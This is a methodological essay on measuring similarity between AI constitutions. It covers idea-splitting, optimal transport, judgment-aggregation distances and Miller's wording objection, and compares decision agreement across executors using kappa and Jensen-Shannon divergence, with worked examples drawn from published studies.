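Principles and ideas often don't match one to one in real constitutions. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the 58 principles of the developer-written constitution. Some principles contained several ideas, and some ideas appeared in more than one principle. The public constitution also contains 95 ideas. If half of each constitution's ideas are shared, coverage is 50% in both directions and the Jaccard index is 0.33. Counting ideas would therefore remove the ambiguity about whether the 50% is a share of the developer's 58 principles or the public's 75.

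Splitting statements into single ideas would still require judgement, because people can disagree about where one idea ends and the next begins. Two people split the public statements independently and then settled their differences. When the team merged duplicates, it reduced thirteen statements about reliability, facts and honesty to eight principles, including one against lying, one against misinformation and one in favour of being reliable, honest and truthful. Another team could reasonably have treated those three as the same idea.

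A language model can split the statements, but it needs clear rules. Bell and colleagues gave their model four examples of how to break up people's descriptions of what an AI should do. One example splits being respectful and avoiding bad language into two principles, while another keeps being respectful and avoiding hateful or offensive language together as one. A model that followed these examples might split one menu's statements more finely than another's, which would lower the overlap without reflecting any real disagreement.

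Statistical selection doesn't solve this problem either. *C3AI* applied a statistical grouping method to the same 58 principles and 300 conversations, and kept 15 principles. Four of these are about cultural sensitivity towards non-Western audiences, traditions and backgrounds, and towards less industrialised or capitalist cultures. A person counting ideas might well have merged the four into one. Another constitution with no such principle would miss four of 15 principles if they were counted separately, but one of 12 ideas if they were merged.

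Splitting can also change what a principle means. One developer-written principle is that a response should be as harmless, helpful and polite as possible without sounding accusatory. If a researcher splits this into separate principles on harmlessness and tone, the model no longer has an instruction to balance them. It seems best to split the principles in both lists by the same written rules, ideally without knowing which list each one came from, and to report the overlap before and after splitting.

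### Matching by weight

Another option is to let a principle match several others in part. Optimal transport does this by spreading a total weight of 1 over the principles in each set and finding the cheapest way to move the weight from one set to the other. If tᵢⱼ is the weight moved from principle i to principle j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, then

transport distance = smallest possible sum of tᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ.

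The total weight leaving each principle in the first set must equal that principle's weight, and the total weight arriving at each principle in the second set must equal that principle's weight.

Suppose one set contains "be honest and polite" and "protect privacy", while the other contains "be honest", "be polite" and "protect privacy". The distance is 0 between the two privacy principles, 0.2 between the combined principle and either of its parts, and 0.9 between privacy and any other principle. If the researcher weights principles by the number of ideas they contain, the combined principle has a weight of 2/3 and every other principle has a weight of 1/3. Half of the combined principle's weight goes to honesty and half to politeness, so the transport distance is 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13.

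If the researcher instead gives every principle in a set the same weight, privacy has a weight of 1/2 in the first set but only 1/3 in the second. The extra 1/6 has to move to honesty or politeness, at a distance of 0.9, which adds 0.15. The combined principle's weight of 1/2 moves a distance of 0.2, which adds 0.10, so the total is 0.25. The distance has nearly doubled because one team combined two principles. Optimal transport can therefore handle splitting and merging well only if the weights are suitable.

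The weights could also come from the votes, so that a mismatch in a very popular principle counts more than one in a principle that only just passed. But as with an optimal assignment, all the weight must be matched. Gulluk and colleagues also use partial transport, which matches only part of the weight. This is more suitable when some principles have no counterpart, but the researcher has to decide how much weight to leave unmatched.

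### Scoring contradictions

In the running example, matching g with i raises the Jaccard index from 0.43 to 0.67, while the rules on medical advice, h and j, count as unmatched. But the index doesn't distinguish conflicting rules from missing ones. Rule j requires what h forbids. If "answer briefly" replaced j, the second set would have no rule on medical advice, but the index would still be 0.67.

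A simple way to separate these cases is to subtract the conflicts from the agreements before dividing by the number of distinct principles:

| Fifth principle in the second set | Agreements | Conflicting pairs | Unmatched principles | Jaccard index | Score with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give medical advice when asked | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | (4 − 1)/6 = 0.50 |
| Answer briefly | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | (4 − 0)/6 = 0.67 |

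This score is 1 for identical sets, 0 for sets with nothing in common and −0.5 for two sets of equal size that contradict each other on everything. It gives a conflict the same weight as an agreement, which is a value judgement. Someone might think that one contradiction about medical advice outweighs agreement on politeness, privacy and creativity together. Researchers should therefore report the number of conflicts alongside the score, for example by stating that the sets address five of the same subjects and conflict on one of them.

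Of the 2023 constitutions, only the developer-written one has a principle on medical advice. The public may still have had a view on it. People could vote on a seed statement that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, but no such principle is among the final 75. The statement "AI should not give advice" failed because too few people agreed with it. But rejecting a ban on advice is weaker than requiring the AI to give it, so counting the missing principle as a conflict would exaggerate the disagreement.

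Other pairs from the two lists are harder to classify. One public principle favours the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement, while a developer-written one favours less concern with benefits to the AI itself, such as self-improvement. Another public principle favours going along with questions "without filter", while a developer-written one favours the response that would be most unobjectionable if shared with children. One response can often satisfy both principles in a pair, so they are not contradictions, but they will favour different responses in some conversations. Coders could label these pairs as conflicting in some cases and record an example, which would make the label easier for others to check.

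### Judging principles alone and together

Even careful matching can miss how people judge a constitution as a whole. Bell and colleagues compared two constitutions of ten principles each. One came from their own method, Grounded Constitutional AI, and the other from Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles only from people's choices between chatbot responses.

Fifty-one people compared the two constitutions. About 80% preferred the one from the new method, both for personal use (41 to 10) and for governing AI in the US (40 to 10, with one tie). Forty-three people judged it more morally grounded, two chose the other constitution, and six called it a tie.

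Another 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the full lists. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the two constitutions' principles on eight of nine questions, including how much people personally agreed with a principle and whether they thought it suitable for governing AI. The principles from the less popular constitution had slightly higher average ratings on all nine.

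This may be because the less popular constitution consists almost entirely of ways to give clear, detailed and relevant answers. Few people would object to any one of these, but a reader who sees all ten may notice that none mentions false information, harm or bias. The other constitution covers all three. When participants explained their choices, all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. Factual accuracy was the most common reason given, although the principle on factual accuracy ranked only tenth of 20 when people rated principles separately.

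Bell and colleagues conclude that constitutions are more than the sum of their parts. The evidence is suggestive, but the two surveys asked different kinds of questions. In one, people rated single principles on a five-point scale, and most principles scored around 4 or higher, which left little room for differences. In the other, people compared two lists directly, so they could express even a slight preference. The surveys also had different participants, and both groups were small.

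The surveys measured approval, not similarity. Matching the principles one by one would probably show that these two constitutions are quite different, since only one has any principles on harm or bias. But unless the researcher assigned weights, this method would count a missing principle on harm the same as a missing principle on step-by-step instructions. A researcher comparing the outcomes of two menus could therefore also show people both complete sets and ask how alike they are and how much it would matter to them which one an AI system followed.

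## Distance between sets whose principles imply one another

Matching compares principles one pair at a time, so it can miss a principle that follows from several others together. Suppose a menu contains these statements:

- p: The AI must not make false statements.
- q: The AI must disclose that it is an AI.
- r: The AI must not deceive users.

Suppose also that everyone takes "deceive" to mean making false statements or hiding that one is an AI. Then r is equivalent to "p and q". If the public adopts all three statements in one run and only p in another, the two sets differ on q and r. But anyone who accepts p and rejects q must also reject r, so scoring this as two differences counts the disagreement about disclosure twice.

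This problem is familiar in judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can combine its members' judgments on connected propositions. The agenda is the list of propositions, each with its negation. A judgment set is complete if it contains either the proposition or its negation for each pair on the agenda, and consistent if everything in it can be true together. To apply this framework to principles, a researcher has to treat the public as having rejected every statement it did not select, even those that only just missed the cut-off.

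### Drastic, Hamming and path-based distance

The drastic distance between two judgment sets is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are not. The Hamming distance is the number of propositions on which they differ, so it can count the same disagreement twice when one proposition implies another. Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, proposed a third measure to avoid this double counting. A set lies between two others if it differs from both and contains everything on which they agree. Two sets are neighbours if no consistent set lies between them, and the distance is the smallest number of steps needed to get from one set to the other, where each step goes to a neighbour.

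Only four complete sets are consistent on the agenda p, q, "p and q", and they form six pairs:

| Sets compared | Drastic | Hamming | Path-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, only p | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All three, only q | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only p, only q | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only p, none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only q, none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, none | 1 | 3 | 2 |

"All three" and "only p" agree only on p. No other consistent set contains p, so no set lies between them and they are neighbours. "Only p" and "only q" agree in rejecting the general ban on deception. The set that accepts nothing also rejects the ban, so it lies between "only p" and "only q", and the distance between those two sets is 2.

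"Only p" is as far from "all three" as from "only q" by Hamming distance, but closer to "all three" by path-based distance. The two measures can also rank pairs of sets in opposite orders. If a menu states the duty to disclose in three equivalent ways, two sets that disagree only about disclosure are 3 apart by Hamming distance and 1 apart by path-based distance, while two sets that disagree only about privacy and politeness are 2 apart by both.

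The choice of distance can also change which set is chosen as the best compromise. In an example from Duddy and Piggins, two people accept all three propositions, two accept only p and three accept only q. A common rule selects the consistent set with the smallest total distance to everyone's judgments. With the path-based distance, that set is "all three", with a total of 5 against 6 for "only q". With the Hamming distance, it is "only q", with a total of 8 against 10 for "all three". The group would therefore adopt the general ban on deception under the path-based distance but reject it under the Hamming distance.

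In the running example, the two principle sets differ on g, h, i and j, so their Hamming distance is 4 if all ten statements form one agenda. But i rewords g, so each set commits the AI to both, even though neither menu offered both. The sets then differ only on h and j. If giving and refusing medical advice are the only options, h and j are opposites and count as one disagreement, so the path-based distance is 1. With 75 independent principles there would be about 4 × 10²² consistent sets, but a researcher doesn't have to list them, because the distances for unrelated groups of principles add up. The researcher only needs to work out the distances for groups whose principles are logically connected.

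### Limits of the path-based distance

Duddy and Piggins prove that theirs is the only metric with two further properties. First, neighbours are always 1 apart, which is not always true under the Hamming distance. Second, if some set lies between two others, the distance between those two must equal the sum of their distances to some other set. Slavkovik and Ågotnes, in *Measuring Dissimilarity between Judgment Sets*, agree that plain counting suits only logically independent propositions, but they call the first property arbitrary outside that proof. The first property also forces every distance to be a whole number.

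They propose instead that neither adding a reworded copy of a proposition nor removing a judgment that follows from others in its set should change the distance. The second requirement seems too strong for principles. Suppose a ban on deception implies a duty to disclose, but not the reverse. The public can then adopt both, only the duty, or neither. Since the duty follows from the ban, the requirement makes "both" equally far from "only the duty" and from "neither". Yet a public that adopts only the duty surely disagrees less with one that adopts both than a public that adopts neither does. The path-based distances from "both" are 1 to "only the duty" and 2 to "neither", the same as the Hamming distances. A one-way implication between two principles therefore doesn't by itself cause double counting, because people can still accept the weaker principle and reject the stronger one.

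The path-based distance is also undefined for inconsistent sets, which a vote can easily produce. Endriss, Grandi and Porello describe the standard example in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2012). Three judges vote on whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether both are true. A majority says yes to each of the first two questions and no to the third, even though each judge's answers are consistent. A high cut-off doesn't prevent this. If 90% of participants accept p, 90% accept q and 80% accept both, a cut-off of 85% selects p and q but not the general ban that follows from them. The researcher would have to add the ban before calculating the distance.

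### Miller's objection

The philosopher David Miller raised a more general problem in 1974, in a debate about truthlikeness, or how close a false theory is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates it with weather forecasts. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, a forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error and a forecast of "cold, dry and still" contains three.

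We could also call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which makes three errors. The second becomes cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which makes only one. There is no purely logical reason to prefer the old terms, even though the new ones may look artificial, because someone who started with "hot" and "Minnesotan" could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

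The same thing can happen with quite ordinary principles. Suppose one menu asks whether the AI should give medical advice, legal advice and financial advice. Another asks whether it should give medical advice, whether it should treat legal questions like medical ones, and whether it should treat financial questions like medical ones. If the AI must either give or refuse each kind of advice, both menus can describe the same eight policies. The table counts how many answers separate each policy from one of giving all three kinds of advice:

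| Policy | Menu about kinds of advice | Menu about equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse medical advice only | 1 | 3 |
| Refuse medical and legal advice | 2 | 2 |
| Refuse all three | 3 | 1 |

The person who words the statements therefore also chooses the units in which a researcher counts differences. The path-based distance doesn't help here, because it equals the Hamming distance when the statements are logically independent, as the three on each menu are.

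In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) show that wording can change the decision as well as the distance. They adapt a 1991 debate about moving the German parliament and government from Bonn to Berlin. In their version, one of three committee members wants to move both, another only the parliament, and the third only the government. If they vote on each move separately, both pass two to one. If they instead vote on whether to move the parliament and whether to keep the two institutions in the same city, the first motion passes and the second fails, so only the parliament moves.

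Cariani and colleagues also prove that the drastic distance is, apart from a change of scale, the only metric that no such redescription can alter. A change of basic terms can turn any two different positions into any other two, so a metric unaffected by these changes must assign the same distance to every pair of different positions. It can therefore show whether two outcomes differ, but not by how much.

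The Hamming distance does stay the same under simpler changes, such as replacing "give medical advice" with "refuse medical advice", which reverses everyone's answer without changing how many answers differ. In *Lost in Translation*, Marquis and Schwind found that methods of revising and merging beliefs based on the Hamming distance withstand the most basic changes of vocabulary, but are less robust than those based on the drastic distance. Real voters may still be affected by a negation. In two experiments, Bonnefon found that framing a set of judgments positively or negatively changed how participants preferred to combine them, which led to large swings in the collective judgment they endorsed.

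### Replies to the objection

One reply is that some terms are more basic than others. "Hot" and "rainy" may correspond to real features of the world in a way that "Minnesotan" does not. Cariani and colleagues doubt that this works for group decisions, since they see no reason for every decision problem to have one primary formulation. For medical, legal and financial advice, there is at least a practical reason to prefer the menu about kinds of advice. One conversation can show whether a chatbot gives legal advice, but it takes two to show whether it treats legal and medical questions alike. In politics the preference might go the other way, since many people would care more about whether an AI treats jokes about two parties alike than about whether it tells jokes about either one. So the reply may settle which menu to use in some cases, but it gives no general rule.

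Another option is to accept that the distance between two sets depends on the vocabulary used to state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this could make different ways of describing the world impossible to compare. This is less of a problem for menus, because a researcher can translate both outcomes into the terms of each menu and report two distances. If the two distances differ, say 1 and 3, readers know that the result depends on the wording.

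Weights can reflect that some principles matter more than others, but they can't undo the reversal by themselves. With the menu about kinds of advice, refusing all three kinds differs from giving all three on every answer where refusing only medical advice does, plus two more, so it is further from giving all three under any positive weights. With the menu about equal treatment, refusing all three is closer to giving all three than refusing only medical advice is, again under any positive weights. Weights become useful only if the agenda contains statements of both kinds. The comparison then depends on whether equal treatment matters more than access to legal and financial advice. People can reasonably debate this, though Polis doesn't ask participants how much each statement matters to them.

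Putting every statement on one agenda without weights doesn't produce a neutral measure. Suppose the agenda contains the three statements about kinds of advice and, for each pair of kinds, a statement that the two are treated equally. Every two policies are then neighbours, so the path-based distance is the same as the drastic distance. The Hamming distance from giving all advice is 3 for refusing only medical advice, 4 for refusing medical and legal advice, and 3 for refusing all advice.

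A more promising approach is to compare the possibilities that principles allow instead of their wording. Logicians call each possibility a model, which is unrelated to an AI model. The distance between two principle sets is then the share of possibilities that only one of them allows. "Give medical advice" allows four of the eight policies, and "give medical and legal advice" allows two of those four. Only the first set allows the other two, so the distance is two out of eight, or 0.25. "Refuse medical advice" allows the four policies that "give medical advice" rules out, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. Rewording the principles doesn't change these distances, as long as the researcher keeps the same list of policies and the same weights.

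However, a set that settles all three questions allows only one policy. Any two different sets of this kind disagree about exactly two of the eight policies, so the distance is again the same for every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to measures of truthlikeness that depend only on how much a claim rules out and whether it is true. Such a measure would put "there are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" about equally far from the truth, which is eight. To say that refusing one kind of advice differs less from giving all three kinds than refusing all of them does, a researcher needs a distance between policies, which means choosing units again. One option is to count the decisions that differ across real conversations, but the result depends on which conversations the researcher includes.

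### When implications are not exact

Principles in ordinary language rarely imply one another as neatly as p, q and "p and q". Suppose that "deceive" also covers misleading someone with true statements. The general ban on deception still implies p and q, but someone can now accept p and q and reject the ban. That position lies between "all three" and "only p", so the path-based distance between those two rises from 1 to 2. This slightly broader definition doubles the distance and removes the whole correction for double counting, even though nobody has changed their vote.

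The result for medical advice is just as fragile, because it assumes that an AI must either give advice or refuse, when it could also provide general information and suggest seeing a doctor. Cariani and colleagues similarly stipulate that the parliament and government must each be in Bonn or Berlin. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, write such assumptions as an explicit constraint that every judgment set has to satisfy. A researcher comparing constitutions could do the same and report how dropping each doubtful implication changes the distance.

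The correction therefore seems safest for plain rewordings and direct opposites, such as one rule that requires a disclosure and another that forbids it. For looser connections, it is better to report both the Hamming and path-based distances, since the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the assumed logic.

Researchers should also do this calculation on the statements people voted on, before anyone rewords them for training, because rewording can remove an implication. "Be honest and polite" implies "be honest", but "choose the response that is most honest and polite" does not imply "choose the most honest response". If one response scores 8 out of 10 for both qualities and another scores 9 for honesty and 2 for politeness, the combined principle favours the first, while the honesty principle favours the second.

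## Applying each principle set to the same cases

If two principle sets lead to the same decisions, it hardly matters that one is about kinds of advice and the other about equal treatment. A researcher who compares decisions doesn't need to choose a vocabulary, but still has to choose the cases and the executor, and either choice can change the result considerably.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

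A case usually consists of a prompt and two possible responses. The executor picks the response that better fits the first principle set, and then the one that better fits the second. The measure is

agreement rate = cases with the same decision under both sets ÷ all cases.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a similar count to score a single constitution by the share of people's choices that a language model reproduces when it follows that constitution.

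In the running example, suppose the researcher has 1,000 prompts, each with one response that answers and one that refuses. Twenty of the prompts ask for medical advice. The executor refuses all 20 with the first set, because of h, and answers all 20 with the second, because of j. With both sets, it refuses ten other prompts, such as requests for a stranger's home address, and answers the remaining 970. The decisions match on 980 prompts, so the agreement rate is 98%.

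Much of this agreement comes from the fact that refusals are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as for two coders. The executor refuses 3% of the prompts with the first set and 1% with the second. Unrelated decisions with these rates would match on 0.03 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.99 = 96.06% of prompts, so

κ = (0.98 − 0.9606) ÷ (1 − 0.9606) = 0.49.

On the 20 medical prompts alone, the executor always refuses with one set and always answers with the other, so the agreement rate is 0%. The agreement expected by chance is also 0%, which makes kappa 0. The decisions are exact opposites, even though a kappa of 0 normally suggests that they are unrelated.

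Kappa for the whole series also depends on prompts that have nothing to do with the disagreement. In every row of this table, the two sets lead to opposite decisions on all the medical prompts and to the same decision on everything else:

| Medical prompts out of 1,000 | Other prompts refused with both sets | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0 | 98% | 0.00 |
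| 20 | 100 | 98% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10 | 99.8% | 0.91 |
| 200 | 10 | 80% | 0.07 |

Statisticians call it a paradox when kappa is low despite high agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this happens when one outcome is very common or when one rater chooses an outcome much more often than the other rater does. Both are true in the example.

Kappa can also change with how the researcher labels the decisions. Researchers often show each pair of responses in both orders, in case the executor favours whichever comes first. If they then record "first response" or "second response" instead of "answer" or "refusal", each label applies to half of the decisions under either set. The expected agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to (0.98 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.96. Anyone who reports kappa should say what the labels were, because the same decisions can have a kappa of 0.49 or 0.96.

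### The choice of prompts is part of the measure

The agreement rate in the example is the share of prompts that don't ask for medical advice. A researcher could get any rate from 0% to 100% by changing the mix of prompts, without changing either set of principles.

A random sample of real conversations shows how often the difference between the sets would matter in use, but it can miss rare subjects. If 2% of conversations ask for medical advice, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and two sets that differ only on medical advice would then seem identical. Even if the sets agree on 1,000 random prompts, the true disagreement rate could be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 different decisions a day for a chatbot with a million daily conversations.

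The alternative is to write prompts that test particular principles or conflicts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to write requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises large savings from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. They checked whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In a random sample of these requests, all five models complied on 76.1% of requests. Among requests selected because the same five models had responded very differently, all five complied on only 17.9%.

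Selecting cases for disagreement is a good way to find where rules are unclear or conflict, but it can't show how common such cases are. Likewise, if a researcher searches for prompts on which two principle sets differ, the agreement rate on those prompts will be low whatever the sets are.

It helps to report agreement by subject. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four responses to each of several prompts, and a language model ranked the same responses by the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI also had a model grade how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Model Spec, then calculated agreement for each section using the most relevant conversations. Agreement was high on fairness and on expressing uncertainty, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism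 of pseudoscience. A researcher comparing two menus could similarly report 0% for medical advice next to the overall 98%.

The responses matter as well as the prompts. If both responses to a question about a rash give advice and differ only in tone, the executor's choice between them can't show whether it would rather refuse. OpenAI generated most of its responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer, which makes such differences easier to detect.

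In some cases, none of the principles may favour either response. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, applied the 21 seed statements from the 2023 public process to two collections of response pairs about safety. For each statement, the model GPT-4o judged which response it favoured, if either. They distinguish three situations:

- consensus, where at least one statement favours a response and none favours the other
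- conflict, where statements favour different responses
- indifference, where no statement favours either response

Statements conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. When neither principle set favors a decision, the executor has to decide on some other basis, so matching decisions reflect the executor's habits and are not evidence that the sets agree.

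An executor may also make the right choice without the principles. Buyl and colleagues asked several models which response was better without giving them the seed statements. When the statements were in consensus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against them in only 9.3% of pairs in one collection and 6.9% in the other. Two sets could therefore agree mostly because neither changes the executor's choices.

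A simple check is to run the executor a third time, without any principles. Suppose in the running example it then refuses the same ten prompts and answers everything else, including the medical questions. In that case, the second set changed no decisions and the first changed 20. The two sets agree on 98% of all prompts, but on none of the 20 where either set changed the decision.

### Comparing probabilities

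The agreement rate treats each decision as fixed, but a language model may decide differently if asked again. If a researcher estimates the probability of each decision, the Jensen-Shannon divergence can compare these probabilities. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q),

JSD = ½ × [sum of Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ)] + ½ × [sum of Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)].

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses it to measure how much a model's answers vary. The divergence is greatest when a model switches from certainly supporting something to certainly opposing it. Some programs use natural logarithms, which make the maximum 0.69, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the scale.

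Suppose the executor refuses a borderline prompt 51% of the time with one set and 49% with the other. A researcher who records only the more likely decision would count this as a complete disagreement, even though the divergence is just 0.0003. If the figures are 51% and 99%, the more likely decisions match, but the divergence is 0.27.

The researcher should calculate the divergence for each prompt and then take the average. In the running example, the divergence is 1 for the 20 medical prompts and 0 for the others, so the average is 0.02. If the researcher pooled the prompts first, they would compare refusal rates of 3% and 1% and get a divergence of only 0.004. If the second set also made the executor refuse 20 requests for legal advice, both refusal rates would be 3% and the pooled divergence would be 0, even though the two sets led to different decisions on 40 prompts.

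### Why the executor matters

A list of principles doesn't state what to do when two of them conflict. Suppose a user asks about a vaccine that is the subject of a political dispute. One response truthfully presents both sides and advises the user to get the vaccine. The other makes a false claim about the dispute but gives no medical advice. In the first set, honesty (a) and balanced political information (g) favour the response with advice, while principle h favours the one without. In the second set, principles a, i and j all favour the response with advice.

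Whether the two sets agree in this case depends on how the executor weighs the principles, even if it reads them correctly. An executor that picks the response that most principles favor chooses the one with advice under both sets, so the sets agree, but an executor that treats the ban on medical advice as overriding chooses differently under the first set, so they disagree.

Clifford and colleagues studied how much this matters. They divide inferring and applying a constitution into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles that might explain people's choices. An annotator decides, for each principle and each pair of responses, which response the principle favours or whether it doesn't apply. An executor turns the constitution into a final choice. In a public process, participants and organisers take the place of the discoverer, but the process still needs an annotator and an executor.

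The researchers used three datasets of people's choices between responses. AlpacaEval covers general instructions, PRISM covers conversations that often involve social or ethical questions, and Chatbot Arena covers requests from users of a public website. Each of six language models, four from OpenAI and one each from Google and DeepSeek, proposed and applied principles for each dataset. For each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers selected a constitution of 30 principles and tested it on choices they had set aside.

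They then kept the principles the same and changed only the executor. One executor was a language model that read the whole constitution and picked a response. The others used fixed rules to combine the annotator's votes on individual principles. A majority vote counts every applicable principle equally, while a priority vote uses only the applicable principle that best predicted people's choices in the training data. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the votes, and boosted trees combine many such trees.

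| Executor | Agreement with the language-model judge | People's choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | – | 64.5% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 60.7% |
| Boosted trees | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| Priority vote | 71.0% | 60.1% |
| Decision tree | 67.3% | 58.0% |

The judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of cases, although they had the same principles. Each pair was included in both orders, so guessing would produce about 50% agreement, and 73.4% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.47. The majority and priority votes agreed more often, on 83.4% of cases, probably in part because they used the same votes on individual principles.

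Clifford and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge fills gaps in the constitution with its own preferences. It can ignore a principle that seems unimportant, interpret a vague one or add a criterion of its own. Some of the constitution's success at predicting people's choices may therefore be due to the judge.

Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4% after the researchers discarded candidate principles that rarely applied or predicted choices poorly, and had a model rewrite mediocre ones using examples of their successes and failures. This suggests that some of the original disagreement came from poor principles, such as one in favour of "more specific hashtags". Principles from a public vote are usually broader, so the figure for them could be higher or lower than 73%.

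The models used as annotators also disagree. Two models favoured the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when one model repeated the task. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied at all in 82.8% of cases, compared with 87.0% for one model repeating the task. The votes were not fully repeatable even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

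Agreement averaged 72.2% but varied with the models being compared. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, favoured the same response 66% of the time on average, while the other pairs did so 75% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat reached 79.9%, almost the same as the rate when one model was run repeatedly. More capable models may therefore interpret principles more similarly, although six models are too few to be confident of this.

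A claim that two principle sets lead to similar decisions is incomplete unless it names the executor. If two sets lead one executor to the same decision in 73% of cases, changing the set has had about as much effect as changing the executor did in this study. Even if agreement is 98% with one executor, it could be much lower with another that gives more weight to the principles on which the sets differ. The researcher should repeat the comparison with several executors, ideally including a simple rule that anyone can check, such as a majority vote. Since a model doesn't always decide the same case the same way, the comparison also needs a baseline from repeated runs with the same set.

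Even with longer, more detailed rules, the results still depend on which model applies them. Zhang and colleagues had three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge 5,000 responses by the full Model Spec. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 67.5% to 76.8%. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 model found nothing false in the resulting curriculum, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission broke the rules on factual accuracy.

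Models disagree much more about how to apply some principles than others. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of these, on recognising a right to equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in more than 85%.

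These figures look more dramatic than the agreement rates for pairs of models because one model that differs from the other four breaks the consensus, while six of the ten possible pairs still agree. Even so, with no consensus in 85% of conversations, pairs can agree at most 66% of the time on average.

He and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement by telling all the models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly or broadly. For the five rules with the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they received no such instruction. A researcher comparing two principle sets could give the executor the same instruction with both. This should make the result easier to reproduce with another model, but the result would then depend partly on the instruction, because a narrow reading of h might allow general information about rashes while a broad one would not.

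### Equal accuracy does not mean equal decisions

Clifford and colleagues also describe two constitutions for the PRISM data with quite different contents that predict people's choices almost equally well. The one from DeepSeek v3.1 Chat favours, for example, understanding the user's concern and considering personal relationships. The one from GPT-4o-mini favours inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. On the test data, the first predicted 65.7% of people's choices and the second 66.0%. The researchers picked this pair because the accuracies were so close, to show that different constitutions can predict the same choices about equally well.

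Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two differently worded constitutions lead to nearly the same decisions, because two rules can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If people preferred an answer to ten of the 20 medical prompts in the running example and a refusal to the other ten, both principle sets would predict ten choices correctly while disagreeing on all 20.

The two accuracies only set limits on the agreement. Let p and q be the accuracies and x the share of cases that both rules predict correctly. Both rules are then wrong in a share 1 − p − q + x of cases. With only two responses to choose from, two rules that are both wrong have made the same choice, so

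agreement rate = x + (1 − p − q + x) = 1 − p − q + 2x.

The share x can't be higher than the lower of the two accuracies. It also can't be lower than p + q − 1, or the correct predictions wouldn't fit into the available cases. If both accuracies are above one half, the agreement rate must lie between p + q − 1 and 1 − |p − q|. For accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%, the range is about 32% to 99.7%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derived such limits to compare how people and computer programs recognise images. They also calculated the agreement expected if two observers' errors are unrelated, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). In their experiments, programs with different designs tended to misclassify the same images, but their errors matched people's only slightly more often than expected by chance.

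| Accuracies | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are unrelated | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.7% and 66.0% | 32% | 55% | 99.7% |
| 75% and 76% | 51% | 63% | 99% |
| 95% and 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 60% and 90% | 50% | 58% | 70% |

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two principle sets agree when the accuracy is moderate, as it is for the two PRISM constitutions. If both sets are 95% accurate, they must agree on at least 90% of cases. But *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that such overlap mostly follows from their accuracy and doesn't show whether they fail on the same cases.

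An agreement of 32% is unlikely for the PRISM constitutions, because each would have to be right wherever the other was wrong. Some people's choices are probably hard to predict from any list of principles, so the two constitutions should share some errors. Each model also applied the constitution it had produced, so even a large difference in decisions could come from the principles, the models applying them, or both.

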